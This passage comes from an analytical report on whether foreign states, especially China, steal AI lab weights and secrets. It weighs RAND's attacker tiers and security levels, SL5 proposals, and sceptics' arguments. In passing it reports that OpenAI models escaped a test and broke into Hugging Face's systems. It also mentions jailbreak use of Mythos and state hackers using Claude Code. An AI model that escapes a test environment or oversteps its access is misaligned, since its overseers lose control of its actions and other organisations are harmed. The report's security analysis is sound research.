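Chhabra also said that the national security stakes were "no longer conjecture or speculative", citing a hacking campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November. A group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organisations, including large technology companies. This is evidence that Chinese state hackers were active and could get access to Anthropic's products, but Anthropic did not report that they had tried to steal its own secrets.

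### Whether the executives would know

Executives' claims about spying are worth considering because executives can see things that outsiders can't, such as access logs, internal investigations and private warnings from the FBI. Executives who say that spies may be succeeding also invite awkward questions from customers and investors, so they have some reason to keep quiet unless they believe it.

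Anthropic has also acted as if it believes the threat is real. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April 2026, partly because the company's Mythos model was "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers". Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams temporarily paused work on most new features. This is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, though Anthropic was also worried about its growing internal use of AI agents.

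However, Amodei's admission was less damaging to him than it might seem, because he was talking about American AI companies in general and did not say that anyone had got into Anthropic. The labs also have commercial and political reasons to talk about foreign threats. Jones (2025) made this point in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, about the hacking campaign that Chhabra later cited.

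Neither Amodei nor the three companies, in their submissions, named a specific theft. A company might not name one because it has to keep quiet while helping with an FBI investigation, or because it has found none.

The labs may also learn less from their own records than one would expect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and used Anthropic's models for things outside their assigned work. The flaw was open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview.

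Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights or got into its core networks. But the company found out from an outside tip. If contractors could misuse a key for weeks without Anthropic noticing, a skilled spy might do so for longer. Amodei was therefore right to say "may", but the company's failure to notice also makes his access to its logs a weaker reason to trust his warning.

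### What the labs have disclosed since

The labs have since made many more details public, but mostly about distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question Claude (Semafor, *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks*, 2026). That September, American labs took similar complaints to the authorities (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). The NSA, CISA and FBI issued their advisory the same month, describing the campaigns as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

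These disclosures do not supply the evidence missing from Amodei's warning, because he was worried about secret methods and the companies had copied outputs. Anthropic's threat report that September (Anthropic, 2026) does not supply it either. It covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the seven subjects CyberScoop lists include distillation and hacking with Claude but not break-ins at Anthropic. A break-in might not have appeared there anyway, because the report is about how people misuse Claude. The claim that people are trying to steal the labs' algorithmic secrets is still an inference, and the price of $100 million is still an assertion.

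The requests have changed more than the evidence has. In March 2025 OpenAI wanted a voluntary partnership with the government. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in 2026, says that governments should require frontier developers to secure their systems. It bases this mainly on an incident in which OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

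Some former officials want AI labs to be required to improve their security because of foreign spies. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarises a December *Financial Times* report in which Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Mehta adds that Anthropic conceded in its August risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. That concession tells outsiders more than Amodei's remark did, because Anthropic was describing its own defences and specified which kinds of attacker could beat them.

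## The view that labs could not stop a determined state

Anthropic's concession in August 2026 covered only its own defences, but RAND (2024) had already judged that no developer could yet protect a model in everyday use from a determined and capable state. RAND thought that developing and installing the missing defences might take about five years.

This view concerns what would happen if a leading state made a lab one of its top targets. It could be true even if no state has tried, so someone can accept it and still doubt the Harrises' claim that China is already inside. It is also easier to support than their claim, because a state's record against other well-defended targets is relevant evidence.

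### Five tiers of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by a RAND team led by Sella Nevo, sorts attack operations into five tiers by staff, time and money, because a system's security depends on who is attacking it. It also lists 38 "attack vectors", meaning ways of getting closer to a model's weights, and estimates how likely each tier is to succeed with each one. The last column shows how many vectors have a better than 60 per cent chance of success, according to the report's scores.

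| Attacker tier | Rough size of the operation | Typical attacker | Vectors above 60 per cent (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | 0 |
| OC2 | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | 2 |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Criminal group, industrial spy, disgruntled employee | 13 |
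| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | State-sponsored hacking group | 18 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help | A leading state pursuing a top priority | 29 |

The methods of attack include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, compromising suppliers, entering buildings and recruiting or blackmailing staff. The experts thought the most extreme method, a military takeover, had at most a 40 per cent chance of working, even for the top tier of attackers.

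Even the most capable states run only a handful of operations at OC5, the top tier, but they can run more than 100 a year at OC4, the tier below. RAND cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A state's hackers could therefore target a lab that is far from the state's top priorities.

The lower tiers may be more dangerous now than they were in 2024. RAND measured an attacker's strength partly by headcount, but one person using AI may now be able to do some of what used to take a team. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the leading labs, said in its testimony *The AI Security Landscape* that AI agents can now carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own. Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a common test of hacking skill.

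### Five levels of defence

Each of RAND's security levels describes a system meant to stop attackers in the tier of the same number. A company gets much of SL1 just by using modern cloud services and standard security products. SL2 is mostly good industry practice, applied without gaps. SL3 adds protection against insiders, mainly by letting fewer people read the weights.

Nevo explained why that number matters in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez (Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees and is 98 per cent sure of each. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so there is nearly a two in three chance of a leak. The 98 per cent is only an illustration, but Nevo doubted that any executive could honestly claim that much confidence in so many people.

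The higher levels also require more independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped half of all attacks, two layers would let through a quarter of them and eight would let through one in 256. The real share would be higher, because an attacker who knows secret flaws in many products can get through several layers. Nevo thought China was well placed to collect such flaws, because its regulations require any organisation with a presence in the country to report the ones it finds to the government, which he said passes them to its hackers.

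At SL5, a lab would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. It would supervise everyone who went near the weights, and would leave a fault unrepaired if fixing it meant connecting an outside device. RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible", since some of the equipment did not exist, and that labs would probably need help from the national security agencies. RAND defines systems at the lower levels as ones that can "likely" stop their attackers, but says only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers.

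### How RAND produced the scores

The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs, and four more used to work at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. More than half therefore had first-hand knowledge of the labs, though RAND did not publish what they said about any particular one.

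A vector could get onto the list if the team found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. Most of the public evidence comes from outside AI, including breaches at American intelligence agencies, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme, and spyware on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company.

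Using evidence from other industries is reasonable, since a method that works on a bank employee may well work on an AI researcher. But that evidence does not show how often anyone has used these methods against AI labs.

The experts scored the vectors from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). They commented on drafts and argued over the scores in workshops. Most gave opinions on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND called the result a "center of mass" of opinion because it could not calculate a true average.

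RAND also ignored an expert's score if the public record contradicted it, as when someone called an attack infeasible although it had already happened. This is sensible, but it probably pushes the scores upwards, because it is hard to think of a record that could prove a method infeasible, whereas one successful attack can prove it feasible.

The hypothetical victim is an average technology company at SL1, not a frontier lab. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief a step closer to the weights. For example, the score of 5 for bribery in the top tier means the experts gave an operation in that tier a better than 80 per cent chance of getting closer to an ordinary company's weights through bribery.

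A real theft would usually take several steps. If an operation needed three independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, it would work about half the time. But a rich attacker who fails can try another route, and the defender has to block every route.

The scores alone therefore can't show that a state would defeat a lab with much better security than SL1. To support that claim, RAND relied on the experts' views about defences and on past state break-ins at organisations that had invested heavily in security.

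### The experts disagreed most about states

The experts largely agreed about what amateurs and criminals could do, but much less about what states could do. Some thought SL3 would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Nevo rejected both extremes in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He thought past breaches had clearly disproved the idea that standard good practice could keep out the best state hackers. But he also said, without giving examples, that countries were known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them. He saw "huge uncertainty" between these extremes about which defences would work for an organisation that also has a business to run.

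He also explained why. Security companies see tens of thousands of low-level attacks every year and can learn from them, but see very few of the best state operations. The experts therefore had the least evidence about the attackers who matter most to this view. It is reasonable to infer that a top state operation would succeed, but "currently not possible" sounds more certain than the experts' range of opinion justifies.

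RAND gave several reasons why its scores might be too low. Attackers probably have methods that no outside expert knows about, and many state operations go undiscovered for years. National security experts told the team that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state also pays much less for each new operation than an outsider would guess, because it already has the tools and staff.

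There are good precedents for this. Russian hackers used an update to SolarWinds' network software to gain hidden access to 18,000 organisations, then exploited more than 200 of them, including the Pentagon and Microsoft. Nevo said they went undetected for about 14 months. In the late 1980s, academics discovered a powerful way of breaking codes, and IBM later revealed that its researchers had known about it since the mid-1970s.

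The public record surely misses many state operations, but how many of those targeted AI labs is unknown. RAND's argument also has the same weakness as Clarke and Knake's argument about hidden cyber weapons, because a lack of known attacks can never count against it. RAND's is stronger, though, because it rests on many verified attacks on other targets.

### Secrets that staff carry in their heads

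RAND's first report left out algorithmic secrets. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied that report's tiers to these secrets with the help of 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten took part remotely. They considered 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the RAND report. Most of the six new ones involve overhearing, watching or talking to people.

In 2024, RAND's experts gave the two weakest tiers of attacker at most a 20 per cent chance of getting closer to the weights through bribery or extortion. The later group rated leaks through people as highly feasible even for those tiers, because such leaks depend more on staff lapses than on the thief's skill.

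The two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In the later study, the experts judged whether each attack vector was feasible, and the team converted their combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore seems to show that most of the experts thought an attack could work, not that it would work more than 80 per cent of the time.

The choice of experts also mattered. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states. Only one of the 20 took part as an AI researcher.

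The strictest level includes a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not recommend that every lab adopt it, and they did not estimate how much damage the theft of a particular secret would do. They pointed out that some discoveries give a lab an advantage for only a few weeks, while others stay valuable for years. A leak can therefore be very likely without doing much damage.

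### From "feasible" to "happening"

To get from RAND's scores to the chance that China has stolen a model, one also needs to know how likely China is to have tried:

chance of theft = chance of a serious attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

Suppose that a top state operation against a lab would have a 90 per cent chance of success. If there is a 10 per cent chance that China has launched one, the chance of a theft is 9 per cent. If there is a 90 per cent chance that it has, the chance of a theft is 81 per cent. RAND's work is about the chance of success, and even there its scores describe a generic company. Neither report estimates the chance that China has launched such an operation.

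That factor depends on what China wants. Lohn told Congress's China commission that China "may want to steal" weights, algorithms or chips, but appeared to be in "a different AI race" from the American companies, which are trying to build the most capable systems at any cost. If he is right, China has good reasons to steal AI technology, but may not launch a billion-dollar operation to steal the best model, since few goals get one.

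Some of RAND's wording makes the first factor easy to forget. RAND wrote that the attack vectors were "not merely theoretical" and that the vast majority had been used in "real-world environments". This is true, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that attackers had used them on AI labs.

RAND also opened its report with the leaks of models from Meta and Mistral. Nevo later said the report was not about this sort of event. Meta planned to release its model anyway and had been giving it to almost anyone who asked, and Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's "overenthusiastic employee". Neither case shows an attacker defeating a company that was trying hard to protect its weights.

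In *Security*, a conference talk, Lisa Thiergart (2025) said that the labs were not protected against a state that made them a priority, and gave the example of the Google engineer who took chip documents. RAND's definitions put him in the third tier, as an insider, so the lab failed to stop a much weaker attacker than such a state. That is worrying and makes success by a state more plausible, but it does not show that a state had mounted an operation.

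The Harrises went further, arguing that because theft would be so easy, it had almost certainly happened. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* presents a campaign as already under way and cites the labs' reports of distillation, which does not require a break-in.

Distillation also shows that an attack with a low feasibility score can be common. In 2024, RAND's experts gave criminal groups and industrial spies only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of succeeding at it, and the top tier of attackers 40 to 60 per cent. By June 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, could cite evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI of large-scale distillation by named Chinese organisations. The experts may still have been right, because they were asked about stealing or imitating a model's weights, and a company can gain a lot from a model's answers without doing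 either. But the scores would have been a poor guide to what Chinese companies would do most often.

### RAND under the six tests

RAND does better on the six tests for threat inflation than most people who issue warnings. It published its definitions, scores and several hundred sources, so readers can check much of the reasoning. But the experts' individual scores are not public, and outsiders can't check the few state techniques that RAND included on the word of experts alone. These techniques matter most at the top tier, where there is the least public evidence.

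RAND also covered weights and algorithmic secrets in separate reports, and distinguished ordinary state operations from top-priority ones. It did not present the worst case as the expected one. SL5 is one of five possible goals, and RAND acknowledged a "lively debate" over how far different models need securing, "if at all".

The view is weaker on the independence of its sources. Nevo led the first report, co-wrote the second, and set out a plan for reaching SL5 in a 2025 essay for IFP, a think tank that promotes science and innovation. The second report took most of its attack vectors from the first. Anne Neuberger, who said in December that the labs should be required to do more, was one of the experts RAND thanked in 2024.

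The labs have adopted the same framework. A speaker in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, another conference talk, called RAND's report "very influential" on company policies. Google DeepMind bases its security levels on RAND's, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company as saying that this refers to RAND's goals and principles, not its detailed benchmarks. A lab, a think tank and a former official who all talk about SL5 may therefore be repeating one body of expert opinion.

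RAND paid for both studies with gifts and its own income, and states that donors have no influence over its findings. But Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the 2024 report, is chief executive of Irregular, an AI security company that promotes the report on its website (Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*). Many of the experts also worked in security, where budgets tend to grow when people sense more danger. Such financial interests are hard to avoid, because the people who know most about state hackers usually make a living from defending against them or from their own past as state hackers.

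RAND's argument does not depend on a deadline or a comparison with war. RAND gives five years as a rough example of how long the defences might take to build. Deadlines play a much larger part in the campaign to build those defences.

### The case for building defences before proof arrives

Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the head of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. Its members include security staff from the labs, former officials and data centre companies. The task force wants American labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Unless something changes, the labs probably won't reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

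The members argue that if a lab waits for proof that a state is stealing its models, it will remain exposed for the years it takes to build defences. A lab can change its passwords in a day, but it needs years to build a shielded data centre or persuade a chipmaker to redesign its products. The proof may also come late, because a competent intelligence service hides what it does.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates on the measures that take longest to put in place. The draft covers buildings, hardware, suppliers and staff vetting. It would keep the weights in an isolated part of the network, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy out, even if every other defence had failed. RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought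 them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link between data centres against a leading state. If nobody can, staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across them. Thiergart had also asked in her talk whether a lab at SL5 could still serve customers.

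In his essay for IFP, Nevo argued that a lab suffers only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and that a lab that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. He wanted the government to develop the defences now and decide later whether to require their use. The government would start with small pilot facilities and might go on to build full-scale secure data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

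One objection is that secrecy will matter less if Chinese models catch up. Thiergart answered that a close race would give each side more reason to sabotage the other. She may be right, but sabotage is a separate danger from theft and needs its own evidence. If supporters of SL5 could switch from theft to sabotage without new evidence, their case would be equally strong whether China was behind, level or ahead.

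The case for preparing early depends on how likely a theft is and how much harm it would do, and it can be made without proof that China has stolen anything. A $20 billion programme with a one in ten chance of preventing a theft would pay for itself only if that theft would cost more than $200 billion. Neither RAND nor the Task Force's draft estimates the likelihood or the harm. The missing estimates matter less for designs, staff vetting and small pilot projects, which cost much less and would show whether SL5 is practical before anyone pays for the data centres.

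## The view that the warnings are overstated

Some sceptics think people exaggerate the harm a theft would do, either because no country can win an AI race or because a new model changes national power only slowly. Others doubt that a theft is likely, arguing that the skill of Chinese researchers is enough to explain China's progress and that nobody has publicly caught a state with a frontier model's weights. Several of these sceptics also think the labs' security is poor.

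### A race without a finish line

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would decide the military balance, which would make its theft a disaster. Alvin Graylin rejects that premise in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Graylin is a fellow at the Asia Society who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. He describes a belief in Washington that whoever builds AGI first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that may be permanent. He replies that AI improves continuously and that rivals will copy each advance. He argues that even superintelligence would give its owner an edge for only weeks or months, unless the owner used it at once in an all-out attack and accepted the retaliation.

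The law professors Arbel and Tokson also argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that a leader often helps its rivals catch up. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips. But they argue that those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill, whereas AI advances spread through papers, access to models and researchers who change jobs.

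If this is right, a theft mostly gives China something it would soon have had anyway, which undercuts Aschenbrenner's claim that leaks would do irreversible damage. These sceptics still largely accept the warnings about security, so their view implies that thefts will be common but that each is less worrying. Arbel and Tokson write that the labs' defences are often too weak to stop state hackers, and that a real race would probably involve espionage. Graylin calls securing software and know-how "almost impossible". He said in a Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, that private labs were leaking their own code "every month or so".

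However, a short lead can still be valuable. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been too dangerous for general release. This supports Graylin's view that software advantages are temporary. But organisations such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, could use those months to find and repair flaws in their software. They would have had less time to do this if a thief had had the weights from the start.

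Graylin also points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But the first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium bomb, whose design spies at Los Alamos had passed to the Soviet Union, so his example also shows that theft can shorten a lead.

People who worry about theft reply that AI is starting to speed up its own development, so a small lead could grow. CNAS cites the Chinese company MiniMax, which says its M2.7 model helped with its own training. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns because chips and electricity will limit progress. They rely partly on scaling laws, which describe how much a model improves with more computing power. Those laws do not measure how quickly AI could discover better methods, so the case for diminishing returns is weaker than Arbel and Tokson suggest. They also concede that a lasting lead is possible if self-improvement is exponential.

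### How long a stolen model takes to matter

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks national power depends on how widely a country uses a technology. He makes this argument in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter, ChinAI. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through new weapons.

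Ding was responding to an Anthropic paper's claim that a government could put a new AI capability into military use "in weeks, not years". He gave the example of three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. A whole army or economy would have far more to reorganise.

Ding also thinks China is bad at spreading technology. Its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite strong suppliers such as Alibaba. On this view, even a perfect copy of the best American model would take years to add much to China's power. This is a reason to doubt that a single theft could overturn the balance between the two countries, but it doesn't show whether the labs can prevent one.

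Graylin agrees that adoption matters more than having the newest model, but he thinks China is good at it. He cites a government plan to bring AI into 70 per cent of industry within four or five years, and a ByteDance chatbot with more than 100 million daily users. If he is right, China might get more out of a stolen model than America gets from the original. So the importance of adoption is reassuring only if Ding is also right that China is weak at it. Neither cloud computing nor chatbot use is a very good guide to how fast Chinese factories or the army could adopt a frontier model.

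Some uses of a stolen model need hardly any adoption. A hacking unit or a lab that wanted help with AI research could use one without changing the rest of the economy. Ding says that self-improving AI might spread faster than earlier technologies, but he doubts it, mainly because of the example of the three engineers. One reader of the newsletter called his neglect of this possibility "an analytical mistake". Ding also says he is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that Mythos found many of Mozilla's systems fairly well protected. But Mozilla is only one organisation, and many others have worse security.

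Ding says little about theft itself. In a footnote on distillation, he questions whether Anthropic should complain, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it pirated half a million books. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't show how much Chinese companies gained from distillation.

### What Chinese labs can do without stealing

Graylin finds it hard to justify the claim that most Chinese advances come from theft or distillation. He writes that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers, and that about half of all AI researchers were born and educated there. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he said that DeepSeek had recruited its team from top Chinese universities, and that a Chinese food delivery company had trained a model close to the frontier on 50,000 Huawei chips.

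Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until 2023 and now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a similar view of Chinese talent. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she called Chinese AI scientists and engineers "genuinely innovative". She thought distillation helped them somewhat but was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up.

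This is a good reason not to treat a strong Chinese model as proof of theft. It also weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that China would be stuck without American breakthroughs. But China might steal even if it doesn't need to, because stealing can save time and money. Skilled researchers can also make better use of stolen secrets. In the same testimony, Toner told the senators that American AI companies were vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

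Graylin's figures are weaker evidence than he suggests. His count of papers covers all of AI, and frontier labs don't publish many of their best methods. The half of the world's researchers that he attributes to China may include many who now work in America, and the Harrises saw Chinese nationals at American labs as a possible route for spying. Graylin also said that nobody at DeepSeek had studied or worked in the United States, but he gave no source. Even if that is true, DeepSeek could have trained its model on the outputs of American models.

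Those who warn about theft reply that distillation explains a good deal of China's progress. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling distillation "part of the reason" for rapid Chinese progress. Both statements are compatible with Toner's, since distillation can matter a lot without being the main cause. She told the Senate that public information does not show how large a role it plays.

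### No public case of stolen weights

The sceptics' simplest argument is that no case made public by early December 2026 shows a state stealing a frontier model's weights. RAND named no state theft among its examples of leaked models, and neither of the two most relevant incidents of 2026 shows one.

In June, the White House restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos. An unnamed person cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said it did so partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Fortune, 2026) adds that the group had allegedly used a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The evidence for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. Even if the group did use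 Mythos, that would not show that it had copied the model's weights.

In October, the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that meetings there often covered proprietary research and unpublished technical progress. If the charge is true, he was after the kind of secret that labs find hardest to protect. But according to Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights or source code. The complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings, and the case offers no evidence about China.

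The lack of a public case is a good reason to doubt Andreessen's claim of nightly downloads and the claims of Gladstone's sources that foreign states regularly stole weights. It is a much weaker reason to doubt RAND's view that a determined state *could* steal them. It is also weak evidence on whether algorithmic secrets have been stolen, because a thief can take those without moving a large file. The labs publicise some bad news, including the recorder and the distillation campaigns, but they can't disclose a theft they haven't noticed.

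Some people who warn about China fill this gap by guessing. In April 2026, after members of an online forum gained access to Mythos without permission, one interviewee told Fortune (2026) that the model had "already been breached by China". The forum members' access shows that Anthropic's controls were weak, which makes Chinese access more plausible, but it is not evidence that China had tried.

### The official who saw no lookalike

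A security official at one of the labs reportedly made the opposite mistake of not worrying about Chinese theft because no model resembling the lab's work had appeared in China. Edouard Harris of Gladstone told the story to The Washington Times (2024), having heard it from an insider who was relaying a conversation between the official and an AI worker. Such an indirect account is poor evidence of what the official said or what other labs believed, but the reasoning is worth examining.

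The absence of a recognisable copy is strong evidence against theft only if a theft would probably have produced one. Suppose someone puts the chance that China has stolen a model at 50 per cent. Seeing no copy should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent if nine in ten thefts would lead to a recognisable copy, but only to about 47 per cent if one in ten would.

A state would have good reasons to hide a stolen model. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a developer could train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then test a suspected copy by typing in the phrase. Exposure would harm the state's diplomatic relations and push the labs to improve their security. Selling access to the copy would probably not be worth that risk, because the thief would have to compete with the original developer on price.

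A thief might gain more by using a stolen model privately than by releasing it. Banerjee thinks the most useful target could be an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* also treats such models as the real risk. A lab that watched only public rankings would probably miss such a theft. It could also miss a theft of methods, since a Chinese company could use an American training technique in a model that looked nothing like the American one.

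Banerjee writes that if open models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, stolen weights are not worth much more than weights anyone can download for free. That may make a state less willing to risk stealing them, although the argument is weaker for an unreleased model that is well ahead of anything public.

The Harrises were right to reject the official's reasoning, but the fact that thieves could hide a theft does not show that one took place. The same article quotes Edouard Harris as saying that American work was "just being stolen on a routine basis", but gives no evidence for this.

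The official's reasoning works better against what the Harrises wrote a year later, when they advised readers to assume that Beijing had passed all the American labs' algorithmic secrets to China's leading AI companies. An intelligence agency can keep a stolen model hidden for years, but companies such as Alibaba and Baidu compete for customers and have a strong incentive to release the best models they can build. If they had all the American methods and still lagged well behind, something else must have held them back, most likely a shortage of chips.

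## How strong security at frontier labs is

People who warn about theft often merge two claims about the labs' defences. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that these defences were hardly better than "random startup security", while RAND judged that no developer could keep out a determined and capable state. The second claim can be true even if the first is false. A large bank, for example, is much harder to break into than a startup, but a leading intelligence service could probably still do it. A lab can reach good industry practice with money and effort, but in RAND's view, stopping a top state operation would take years of work and probably the government's help.

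### Whether Google DeepMind admitted to level 0

To support his claim in Situational Awareness that AI labs have startup-level security, Aschenbrenner cited one company document, the first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, from May 2024. He wrote that the company's staff "admit to being at level 0", meaning "only the most banal and basic measures".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out five security levels for model weights. Level 0, labelled "Status quo", consists of "industry standard" measures such as multi-factor authentication, basic access controls and tests in which friendly hackers attack the company's systems. Google DeepMind did not state which level it had reached.

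Aschenbrenner evidently took "status quo" to mean Google DeepMind's own current practice, a natural reading because the higher levels describe changes the company might make, such as ending researchers' direct access to the weights. A reviewer read it the same way in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* and was surprised, having assumed that Google was already at about level 2 or 3. But the label could also mean the usual practice across the industry. It is therefore fair to infer that Google DeepMind was at level 0, but Aschenbrenner presented this inference as the company's own admission.

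Google DeepMind equated its level 1 with roughly RAND's SL3, so level 0 covers everything below that, including the good industry practice of SL2. Level 0 therefore would not have meant startup-grade security anyway. Aschenbrenner himself thought Google probably had the best security of any lab because of its existing infrastructure. He was right that level 0 would be too weak against a capable criminal group, the sort of attacker SL3 is meant to stop.

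The framework also covers only model weights. Aschenbrenner was more worried about algorithmic secrets, and he based his claims about those on what he had seen and heard in San Francisco.

In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed that most labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. When he left Anthropic in 2022, its security team was two people working part-time. By the time of the talk, it had grown to a few dozen and was due to double. Anthropic may well have had a startup's security in 2022, but few startups employ that many security staff.

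Being more secure than a startup is not a high standard, though. Ladish described how Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers mostly not much older than teenagers, got into the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022 by tricking people. They stole source code and the login details of 71,000 employees without using any secret software flaws. They also took source code from Microsoft.

Anthropic's stated aims at the time were also modest. Until May 2025 it released all its models under a baseline standard that included defences against "opportunistic attempts to steal the weights", according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*. That wording does not cover spies who deliberately target a lab. For model weights in 2024, "random startup" was therefore an exaggeration, at least for Google and Anthropic, but the labs' defences were still much too weak for what they were protecting.

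### The flaws at OpenAI

The most serious specific allegation about OpenAI comes from the former researcher, who told Harris and Harris about two security flaws. They blacked out the technical details. He said OpenAI's own testers had found one of the flaws and recorded it in internal documents and Slack channels. He believed that flaw would have let any employee copy weights off the servers without anyone noticing. He said security staff and managers knew about both flaws, but he didn't know whether anyone had ever fixed them.

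If his account is accurate, OpenAI was good at finding flaws but slow to repair them. A company with no testers might never have known about the flaw that let employees copy weights. But knowing about it did not protect the weights, and any spy who could read the company's Slack could have used the written record as a guide. Harris and Harris argued that if the news had reached them, China had probably heard it too. That is a guess, since they heard it only because the researcher chose to talk to them.

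OpenAI told TIME that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to" but that they "appear outdated". It did not deny that the flaws had existed. But the allegation comes from one person, whose description outsiders cannot check, and he did not claim that anyone had used the flaws to steal a model.

Several researchers told Gladstone that security at the frontier labs had improved somewhat over the previous year but was still completely inadequate against a state.

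### The data centres

Perrigo's April 2025 TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, covers the same investigation, with more detail on the data centres that house the models. The Harrises had visited a big technology company's data centre with former special forces soldiers who specialised in cyberespionage. They concluded that even the newest sites, including those OpenAI was building for its Stargate project, were probably vulnerable.

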